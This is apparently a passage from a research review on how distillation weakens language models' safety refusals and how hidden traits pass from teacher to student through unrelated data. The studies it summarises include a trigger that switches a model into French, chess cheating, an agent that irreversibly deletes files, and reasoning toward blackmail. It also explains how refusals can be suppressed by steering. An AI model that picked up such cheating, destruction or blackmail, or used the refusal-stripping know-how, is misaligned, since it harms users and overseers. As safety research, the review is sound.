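Each version trained on only 1,600 examples. When Cao and colleagues updated all the weights of two models instead of using LoRA, the models complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests, up from 3% or less. A company training on five million answers could easily cause that much damage unless it added its own safety training. But the size of the loss is hard to predict, since versions of one model trained on the same dataset with different random seeds differed by up to 26 points.

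### What changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might refuse less because it forgets its safety training, or because training it only to be helpful works against its training to be harmless. A falling refusal rate doesn't show whether the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or still does but refuses less.

To find out, Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation as

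$$d' = \frac{\bar s_{\text{harmful}} - \bar s_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar s$ is the probe's average score for each kind of request and $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the scores. Dividing $d'$ after fine-tuning by $d'$ before it gives the share of the separation that survived.

At the last token of the request, every version kept at least 97% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. In a chat model's input, a few formatting tokens follow the request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. At the last of these, just before the answer begins, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the separation, while the others kept 87%. The versions with weakened refusals therefore still represented which requests were harmful, but the distinction was weaker at the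 point where the answer starts.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns harmful requests into refusals. In its survey of the research, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) includes another explanation, that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The two explanations are consistent. Nearly every answer in a distiller's file starts by helping, so the text loss repeatedly makes helpful openings more likely. If refusals depend mainly on the opening words, this could weaken them without changing much else.

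The change also happens quickly. In the runs where refusals weakened, the median separation at that last token had halved after the first 200 examples. All these models answered without a reasoning trace, and the largest had 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to a frontier student.

### Three teacher and student pairs

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation with students that already refused harmful requests. The teacher and student were Llama models with 8 and 3 billion parameters, Gemma models with 9 and 2 billion, or Qwen models with 7 and 3 billion. The students trained on about 11,000 harmless examples from the Dolly dataset. Half of the loss came from Dolly's written answers and half from matching the teacher's token probabilities, so this wasn't black-box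 distillation.

The researchers distilled each student twice, once on examples with the usual chat formatting tokens and once on examples in plain text. The table gives attack success rates, all measured with ordinary chat formatting.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | After plain-text distillation | After chat-format distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
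| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

All three students became less safe when they trained in chat format. The rises of four and five points on SORRY-Bench could be due to chance, since the test has about 440 prompts, but Gemma's 35-point rise is too large for that.

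The teacher may have contributed little to the students' loss of refusals. Budathoki and colleagues also fine-tuned the students in chat format on Dolly's answers, without a teacher. Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench then reached 53.2%, slightly higher than with distillation, and Qwen's reached 41.7%. Llama on HarmBench was an exception, at 22.5% without a teacher and 39.8% with one. The teachers also seem to have been fine-tuned on the same data before distillation, which may have weakened their own refusals.

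Part of the large safety advantage that plain-text training shows in the table comes from testing the students in chat format. When the researchers sent the SORRY-Bench prompts as plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text gave harmful answers to 41.0% of them, up from 19.9% before distillation. For Qwen, the figure rose from 44.9% to 57.7%. Anyone running open weights can choose the format, so a tester who uses only the standard chat format could miss much of the damage.

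The students that trained on plain text also learned less. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text and to 30.2 with chat formatting. Budathoki and colleagues argue that learning less doesn't explain the difference in safety, because the plain-text Llama student was less useful than a Llama fine-tuned in chat format without a teacher, yet did worse on HarmBench. But that argument depends on the 29.8% in the table, which fell to 12.6% when they used a different distillation loss.

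### A medical student with an unsafe teacher

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, December 2025) reports an experiment much closer to the invented case. Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 harmless medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and collected its answers. They then trained Llama 3 8B on 25,000 of the question and answer pairs for about $12. They used a safety classifier to assess how Meditron, the trained Llama model and the untuned Llama model answered 50 harmful medical prompts, such as requests for help with forging a medical licence.

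For a sample this small, the Wilson interval is more reliable than the simpler formula used for the invented 500-prompt test. With $n=50$ and $z=1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Model | Unsafe answers | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 3 8B | 23 of 50 | 46% | 33% to 60% |
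| Teacher, Meditron-7B | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52% to 78% |
| Student | 43 of 50 | 86% | 74% to 93% |

The student and the untuned model got different verdicts on 22 prompts. Since the student gave 20 more unsafe answers overall, it must have given the unsafe answer on 21 of these prompts and the safe answer on the other. The 95% interval for the rise in unsafe answers is therefore about 25 to 55 points, so the training clearly made Llama less safe.

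The teacher, Meditron, was itself unsafe on two-thirds of the prompts, so it is much less clear that the student failed to inherit a safe teacher's behaviour. Jahan and Sun call Meditron safety-aligned, but its developers had warned that it wasn't yet adapted to deliver medical knowledge safely. The student may have learned some of its unsafe behaviour from Meditron, but it still ended up less safe than its teacher. The two models got different verdicts on ten prompts, and the student was the unsafe one every time.

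Jahan and Sun also say Meditron failed to refuse only 14% of the harmful prompts, which is hard to reconcile with 66% of its answers being unsafe. At least 26 of its 50 answers must then have counted as both refusals and unsafe. A reply could open with a warning and then give dangerous instructions, but it would be surprising if more than half did so. The safety classifier or the count of refusals may be wrong.

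In a larger test with 5,000 harmful prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 65.3%, Meditron to 48.9% and the untuned model to 47.7%. Another language model wrote these prompts by paraphrasing each prompt in a smaller set about 100 times, so they provide much less independent evidence than 5,000 separately written prompts would. The results still support the main finding that the student was the least safe of the three.

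More training data seemed to do more damage. A student trained on 5,000 answers was unsafe on 76% of the 50 prompts, and one trained on 10,000 was unsafe on 86%. Even a student trained on 1,000 answers from one medical dataset was unsafe on 68%. A student trained on MedQA, which did almost no harm in Cao and colleagues' experiments, was unsafe on 84%. The two studies used different answers, models and amounts of training, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

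### DeepSeek's own students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples from R1. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 had received safety training on 106,000 prompts, but DeepSeek documented no such training for the smaller models.

The largest student started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model with safety training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models.

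| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1 student | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to 5,694 harmful prompts | 52.9% | 46.0% | Llama |
| Safe answers to 377 cyberattack requests | 27.1% | 22.3% | Llama |
| Safe responses in 500 tests of running code | 70.4% | 43.2% | Llama |
| No phishing attempt in 200 conversations | 4.0% | 0% | Llama |
| Successful jailbreaks, 810 prompts | 82.1% | 74.6% | R1 student |
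| Successful prompt injections, 251 tests | 25.1% | 39.0% | Llama |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that distillation compromised safety in all the tests, although the student resisted jailbreaks somewhat better. They observed that reasoning models sometimes identified the danger in a jailbreak while reasoning about it. The reasoning trace could itself be unsafe, however. On the 5,694 harmful prompts, 46.0% of the student's final answers were safe, but only 40.4% of its traces were.

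Reasoning can also lead a model from caution to compliance. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined s1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on maths problems with reasoning traces from R1. The fine-tuned model was much more likely to comply with harmful requests than the original. As it reasoned about a harmful request, its internal signal of harmfulness weakened and its signal of compliance grew. Training on short maths solutions did little damage in most of Cao and colleagues' models, but a distiller can't assume that training on maths problems with long reasoning traces will do as little.

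Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six R1 students in Chinese. On average, the students refused 59.4% of risky questions, compared with 60.7% for the "before" group. The share of answers Zhang and colleagues considered responsible fell from 55.6% to 50.7%, but the share of harmful answers also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%.

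The results behind these averages varied by model. The share of harmful answers fell most in the smallest student, from 15.8% to 7.1%. In the 14-billion and 32-billion Qwen students, it rose from zero to 1.3% and 0.9%, or about six and four answers respectively. All six students refused fewer questions about discrimination than the models in the "before" group.

A more basic problem is that these figures are not a before-and-after comparison for five of the six students. Zhang and colleagues used a chat version as the baseline for every student, but DeepSeek's own list of starting models gives a chat version only for the 70-billion-parameter student. The other five started from pretrained models, including two that Qwen had specialised for maths, so each was compared with a sibling model.

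Those five students refused between 59% and 63% of the risky questions, almost the same as the chat versions, although they hadn't started with the chat versions' safety training. They probably learned many of their refusals from DeepSeek's data, but it's impossible to say how many because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the pretrained models, which may have refused some questions already. Unlike a competitor interested only in coding, DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had no reason to delete its refusals.

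The 70-billion-parameter student is the only one with the right baseline, and it became slightly safer in Chinese. Its refusals rose from 52.5% to 55.1% of the questions, and its harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. In Zhou and colleagues' English tests, the same student mostly became less safe. The tests differed in both questions and language, so either could explain the different results.

### Ability without refusals

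Zhou and colleagues compared how much harm unsafe answers from Llama 3.3 70B and its distilled version could do, using questions that both models had answered unsafely. Two automatic scoring models rated the distilled version's answers as more helpful to the person asking. In simulated phishing conversations, the distilled version averaged 1.96 out of 5 for persuasion and related skills, compared with 1.61 for Llama. It also refused fewer harmful requests than Llama did.

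The medical experiment is weaker evidence of this. Jahan and Sun say the student acquired Meditron's medical ability without its safety, but they measured how closely its answers resembled Meditron's, not whether they were medically correct. By their main measure of similarity in meaning, the untuned Llama model's answers were closer to Meditron's than the student's were.

Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that harmless outputs from a guarded model can increase another model's ability to help with harmful tasks, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning about dangerous abilities. A student could therefore keep all the refusals it had before distillation and still be more dangerous if someone gets around them.

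## How traits pass through data that do not mention them

Training on ordinary answers can weaken a student's refusals, whether a person or a machine wrote the answers. Subliminal learning depends much more on the source, because the student picks up a trait of the particular model that wrote the data, even though the data do not mention it. If a competitor collected only coding answers, its model might still pick up some of the teacher's caution, or faults that nobody could find by reading the answers.

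### Owls, wolves and lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, in a paper that *Nature* published the following year. They told a model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, and the copy developed a preference for owls, as VentureBeat reported. Code and reasoning traces for maths problems also carried traits. Number lists from a misaligned model passed on harmful tendencies, such as calling for crime and violence. The researchers also used other models to look for the traits in the data, but these failed to detect them.

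Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They gave one copy, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love a particular animal, then had it extend sequences of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers and trained another copy, the student, on them without the instruction about animals. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves.

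That was the best result from eight sizes of LoRA adapter. The smallest adapter gave 1%, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues updated all the model's weights. It also mostly disappeared when they removed Qwen's usual system prompt before asking the questions. They consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass on traits dependably.

Other researchers found the same effect in all eight new training tasks they tried, though the results were erratic (*Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, 2026). In a summarisation task, a liking for whales passed to the student almost perfectly, but a liking for giraffes didn't pass at all.

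### The theorem and a model with two weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards a trait. The student then takes one small step towards copying the teacher's outputs, on inputs of any kind. The student's step can't point away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are at right angles, the student's step brings it closer to the trait.

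In symbols, $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point, $f(x;\theta)$ is the model's output for input $x$, and $L_{\text{trait}}$ is a loss that falls as the trait gets stronger. The teacher moves in the direction $u=-\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$, in which that loss falls fastest, and arrives at $\theta_T=\theta_0+\varepsilon u$. If the student reduces half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, with learning rate $\eta$, its step is

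$$\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top\big(f(x;\theta_T)-f(x;\theta_0)\big)\right] \approx \eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\,u\right]$$

where $J(x)$ records how much each output changes with each weight. The overlap between the two steps is then

$$u\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\,u\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

because a squared length is never negative. For small steps, the student's trait loss changes by about $-u\cdot\Delta$. It therefore falls, unless the teacher's step left its outputs on these inputs unchanged. The inputs don't have to have anything to do with the trait.

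Suppose a model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its answer to a number question is $ab$, and its preference for owls is $a$. Teacher and student both start at $(1,1)$, so both answer 1. Training the teacher to like owls more moves its weights to $(1.1,\,1)$, which changes its answer to 1.1.

The student is trained only on that 1.1. Its error is 0.1, and at $(1,1)$ changing either weight reduces the error equally, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the student moves to $(1.05,\,1.05)$. Its liking for owls has risen from 1 to 1.05, half as much as the teacher's, although its training included no questions about owls.

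Another student is trained on the same answer but starts at $(-1,-1)$. It also answers 1 at first, so nobody could tell the two students apart by asking number questions. But to get closer to 1.1, it has to move to $(-1.05,\,-1.05)$, which makes it like owls less. The theorem doesn't cover this student because it didn't start where the teacher did.

### From one step to a real training run

Real training takes thousands of steps, and the first step already moves the student away from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the overlap lasts in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used a small network for reading handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that had no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started with the same weights, saw only random noise, and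 learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs.

The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. 78% of its training steps pointed slightly towards digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed only the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well as before. So the overlap in the theorem causes the transfer, at least in this small network.

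In language models, the trait seems to pass from teacher to student as a direction in the model's internal state, much like the refusal direction König and colleagues used to suppress refusals. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's internal state on average, and how training on the numbers shifted the student's. The two shifts grew more alike during training. Resetting the student's state to its original value along that direction removed more than half of the trait. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to an untrained model had no effect on its preferences, and those four preferences didn't pass to students either.

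It is less clear which part of the numbers carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the signal is at the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. A distiller who rewrites the teacher's answers before training, perhaps to remove a watermark, might therefore also remove a hidden trait.

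### Skills, triggers and cheating at chess

A refusal policy is a more complicated trait than a liking for wolves, since the model has to comply with some requests and decline others. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complicated traits could pass between Qwen models with the same starting weights.

One teacher had learned to count letters. A student trained on its answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. Students trained on unrelated answers from the ordinary model didn't improve. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. The researchers steered a third teacher to tamper with chess games in order to cheat. A student trained on its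 number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

However, the French and chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens as well as its text, and customers of a closed model don't normally get those probabilities. In another setup, the researchers passed on the French habit through plain text, but they used 4.5 million number sequences. When they tried to pass on a completely new skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, the student trained on text learned only the format of the answers.

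### Teachers and students from different families

In the original experiments, a preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues suggest that transfer fails when two models represent the same trait along different internal directions. They found that adding a trait direction to OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, made the model worse at predicting number lists that Qwen had written under the influence of the same trait.

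Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with control students whose teachers had none. The table shows how often a student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among the students that did.

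| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

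All these rates are well above chance, so a trait can pass between models that don't share starting weights. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers models that share them. But the gains between different models are mostly tiny, and the largest ones in Pythia often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general command of language. Most of these models have 160 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial chatbot.

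Results differed for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities. A liking for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and teachers with the student's own starting weights had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text, so the trait isn't very well hidden. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer.

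Ordinary prose can also carry a trait in more ways than a list of numbers can. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes open models trained on answers to 1,000 everyday questions by GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The author dropped every answer that contained the name of a model or a lab. After one pass through Claude's answers, a large Qwen model identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic. The post's explanation is that Qwen had already learned during pretraining to associate this way of writing with Claude. If so, a distiller who replaces every "Claude" in the data could still produce a student model that calls itself Claude.

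Worse habits may pass between models in a similar way. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, a Nemotron model trained on answers from Google's Gemma picked up Gemma's reasoning in favour of blackmail. The author chose models from different families to rule out subliminal learning, so the result suggests that the trait passed through the content or style of the answers.

### How much of a teacher's lost refusals a student picks up

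Researchers have studied the transfer of refusals less than the transfer of animal preferences. König and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct each answer 1,000 harmless prompts with its refusals suppressed to five different degrees. They also collected answers from the unaltered models. After discarding garbled answers, they trained a separate student on each set, starting each time from an unaltered copy of the teacher. They then tested teachers and students on 100 harmful prompts.

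Their transfer ratio is the rise in the student's attack success rate divided by the rise in the teacher's:

$$\tau(\alpha) = \frac{A_{\text{student}}(\alpha) - A_{\text{student}}(0)}{A_{\text{teacher}}(\alpha) - A_{\text{teacher}}(0)}$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate, and a more negative $\alpha$ suppresses refusals more. A ratio of 0 means the student picked up none of the teacher's loss of refusals, and 1 means it picked up all of it. The table leaves out the weakest steering, which hardly changed the teachers.

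| Measure | No steering | $\alpha=-0.10$ | $\alpha=-0.15$ | $\alpha=-0.20$ | $\alpha=-0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, Llama teacher | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
| Attack success, Llama student | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Transfer ratio, Llama | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Attack success, Qwen teacher | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Attack success, Qwen student | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
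| Transfer ratio, Qwen | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Llama's student kept nearly all its refusals until its teacher had lost almost all of its own. Qwen's student began to lose refusals earlier and lost more of them. At the strongest setting, about a fifth of the Llama teacher's test answers were nonsense, so 0.25 is probably a better estimate for Llama than 0.32.

The transfer may not have been hidden, even though the prompts were harmless. König and colleagues didn't filter the answers for signs of caution. A teacher with suppressed refusals may add fewer warnings or decline fewer harmless requests, and a student could imitate that. They also didn't try steering the teachers in a random direction, which would have shown whether any disturbance of this size does the same damage.

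Students that trained on the unsteered models' answers to harmless prompts were about as safe as those models, whereas training on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets had made other models much less safe. Training a model on its own answers may do less damage because it requires so little change.

### The agent that deleted files

An agent's faults can do damage even when no one asks for anything harmful. The original abstract of *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reported that a teacher with a habit of deleting things passed it to a student through safe tasks. The student's deletion rate was 100%, against 5% for an untrained model, but that test had only 20 tasks. In a November 2026 revision with 1,500 trials per configuration, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) put the rates at 35.5% and 1.2%.

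Researchers first trained a Llama teacher to choose destructive actions, such as deleting files or records. The teacher then wrote short plans for safe tasks, and a filter removed every plan containing a word connected to deletion, leaving about 145 plans on average. The researchers trained a student with the same starting weights on the remaining plans. They then tested the student in ambiguous situations, such as an account with unusual login activity, and counted how often its first action was destructive.

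The results behind the average varied widely, with three training runs giving 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Part of the effect was unrelated to deletion, since a student whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks still acted destructively 16.4% of the time. Dang and colleagues think the short plans taught students to act immediately instead of investigating first.

In a second test, the agent could look around before acting, and its actions took effect. The student destroyed something irreversibly in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model. Students of two teachers without the deletion habit did so in 5.4% and 11.2%. This is much better evidence than the first test that the habit itself had passed on.

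A language model checked 1,200 of the filtered plans for any hint of deletion and found one. Students trained without that plan were no safer. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit. One possible cause is the filter, which removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans. The selection of tasks that remained could contain information about the teacher, even if every remaining plan was harmless.

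With a Llama teacher and Qwen students, the destructive rate was 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for untrained Qwen. But one of the three students had a rate of 3.6%, well below the untrained model's, so this is weak evidence of transfer between model families.

### DeepSeek's political answers

In July 2026, CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested whether a student would inherit DeepSeek's reluctance to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash. The students started from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and trained on finance problems, with nothing in the data about Chinese politics. CTGT's founder posted the results on Hacker News as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

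CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions to separate reluctance about China from reluctance about painful subjects in general. One pair asked about the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with a sample of human ones. On the core political questions, DeepSeek's scores for the two questions in a pair differed by 45 points on average. Every student's gap stayed within one point of its level before distillation. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of them, while a student described "internment-type facilities", according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone new research shows*.

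This is a company's own result about a single pair of model families, and CTGT sells distilled models to firms that worry about inherited censorship. More importantly, CTGT didn't run the experiment with a student that shared DeepSeek's starting weights. If such a student had also stayed the same, the cause would have been something other than the difference in families, perhaps the small, narrow training set. CTGT says it will try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen student next. Semafor notes that CTGT also didn't test prompts that trigger general safety rules. Still, declining to discuss Tiananmen Square is a kind of refusal, and training on finance answers evidently didn't pass it to gpt-oss.

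### The Shenzhen student and the lab's own student

The hypothetical competitor trained on text alone and started from a model it already owned, so the theorem doesn't apply to its student. The experiments closest to its situation found little or no transfer. If it collected mostly coding answers and deleted the refusals, almost none of the Californian lab's safety training should pass unseen to the student, and the student is also fairly unlikely to pick up hidden faults that way. If it collected general conversation, the student would probably pick up more of the teacher's manner, including some visible caution.

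Hidden traits could pass much more easily if the competitor had started from an open-weight model that the Californian lab had released, and if the lab had built that model and its closed one from the same base. Outsiders usually don't know whether two of a lab's models share a base.

A lab that distils its own models runs a greater risk, but not in every case. A large teacher and a small student can't have the same weights, and in the number experiments a difference in size made most transfer weak. The risk is highest when a lab trains one version of a model on the answers of another version from the same base. Cloud told VentureBeat that developers who do this should consider whether the version writing the data has other properties they don't want to pass on. For instance, a version that learned to cheat in training would be a bad choice to write the next version's maths solutions.

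The theorem applies to good traits as much as to bad ones, so a lab might be able to pass on caution this way. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer actions that could be undone. On tasks that called for a deletion, its students chose the reversible option 82.7% of the time, compared with 1% for the untrained model. But the filter removed only destructive words, so the students may have learned the preference from the explicit content of the plans. A direct test for refusals would train a pretrained model with no safety training on a safety-trained version of the same model's answers about a subject such as accounting, then count how often it refused harmful requests.

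## How to distil a model so that refusals survive

A developer who has permission to distil a model and wants a safe student needs to plan for refusals, because training on harmless answers can weaken the refusals the student already has. The developer can add the teacher's refusals to the training data, but this sometimes backfires. Newer methods have the student write its own refusals or learn from a modified copy of itself.

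### Adding the teacher's refusals

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes a test of the obvious remedy, which is to train the student on the teacher's answers to safety prompts. The researchers sent o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from the safety test set XSafety. They used LoRA to train three student models on the answers, then tested them on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Six of those languages were absent from the training data. o1-mini itself answered 3.1% of the test prompts unsafely.

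| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers before training | 12.5% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Unsafe after training on all the answers | 13.9% | 21.6% | 8.3% |
| Unsafe after training on plain refusals only | 5.9% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| School maths before training | 70.4% | 60.6% | 92.1% |
| Maths after training on all the answers | 62.6% | 53.0% | 87.5% |
| Maths after training on plain refusals only | 61.5% | 55.3% | 87.7% |

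Llama's rise from 12.5% to 13.9% could easily be due to chance, but the rises for Gemma and Qwen recurred when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. Larger students also became less safe, with the rate rising by 8.4 points for Llama 2 13B, 6.8 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.9 for Qwen3 14B.

The researchers think several causes combined. The students may have magnified small weaknesses in o1-mini. Such narrow training may also have made them forget their earlier safety training, which the researchers consider the most important cause. The researchers also suspect that the answers used for training contributed. A language model classed about a third of these as "boundary" answers, which discuss a dangerous subject but stay safe. A student that imitates them may learn to engage with the subject without learning where o1-mini would have stopped.

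The results with plain refusals support this suspicion. Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been before training, and Gemma's rise more than halved. Maths scores fell about as far as before, so a student can forget some of its maths and still refuse more, which counts against forgetting as the main cause. But the plain refusals made up only 57% of the answers, and the researchers don't report training on a random selection of the same size, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

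Copying refusals worked better in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). As one of their baselines, Qin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for safe answers to XSafety prompts in four languages and trained four student models on its answers. The failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 8.5% for Llama 3 8B, from 21.7% to 17.1% for Qwen3 8B and from 20.3% to 15.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, but rose from 22.0% to 26.0% for Llama 2 7B. The starting rates are higher than in the table because Qin and colleagues also count nonsensical answers as failures. They explicitly asked GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests, so its answers may have contained fewer borderline discussions than o1-mini's.

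The training also reduced all four students' general knowledge. Llama 3's score on a multilingual multiple-choice exam fell from 48.2% to 17.7%. Guessing would give 25%, so the student had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

### Matching probabilities, with or without another model

A developer who has the teacher's weights can match its token probabilities instead of copying its text, but this isn't necessarily safer. The o1-mini study cites an anonymous paper in which matching probabilities damaged safety about 50% more than training on text did. Results look better with on-policy distillation.

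The same model can serve as both teacher and student. Qin and colleagues' own method, multilingual self-distillation, relies on models usually refusing more reliably in English than in a language such as Javanese. The student gets a harmful request in Javanese. The teacher gets the same request, its English translation, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its probabilities at each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay frozen.

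Most tokens in an answer have little to do with refusing, so the method gives each position a weight:

$$w_t = \left(1-\frac{H_t}{\log 32}\right)\left(1-p_t\right)$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy, or spread, of the teacher's probabilities over its 32 most likely tokens, and $p_t$ is the student's probability for the teacher's most likely token. If the teacher puts all its probability on "cannot" as the next word, the weight is 0.8 when the student gives that word 20% and 0.05 when the student gives it 95%. The method then rescales the weights so that they average one over the answer.

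The next table compares several ways of training Qwen3 8B. The second test has 500 prompts in each of the same ten languages.

| Who writes the training text | Who supplies the probabilities | Failures on MultiJail | Failures on second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 21.7% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o | Nobody | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| Student | Qwen3 8B, shown a safe answer | 12.9% | 13.7% |
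| Student | Qwen3 32B | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Student | Qwen3 8B, shown the English request | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Student | The same, with token weights | 10.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, shown the English request | The same, with token weights | 9.9% | 6.5% |

Differences of about a point may mean little, but every version in which Qwen3 8B wrote the text clearly beat copying GPT-4o. The much larger Qwen3 32B was no better as a teacher than the student's own model with a translation. This helps developers who can see only the original teacher's text, because self-distillation requires only the student's weights.

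Llama 3 8B improved even more. Its failure rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, and its exam score stayed at 48.2%. In Swahili, which was absent from the training data, its failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. Qwen3 8B still failed on 68% of the Swahili prompts, but mostly because its answers made no sense. The main experiments measured knowledge and maths but not over-refusal, so a developer using this method would have to check for over-refusal separately.

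### Refusals in the student's own words

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) train the student on text alone, written by a frozen copy of the student. They put a short instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the copy that the prompt is harmful and to refuse it. The copy writes a reasoning trace and a refusal. It also answers harmless prompts, without the instruction. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest. The instruction doesn't appear in the training prompts, so the student learns to refuse without it.

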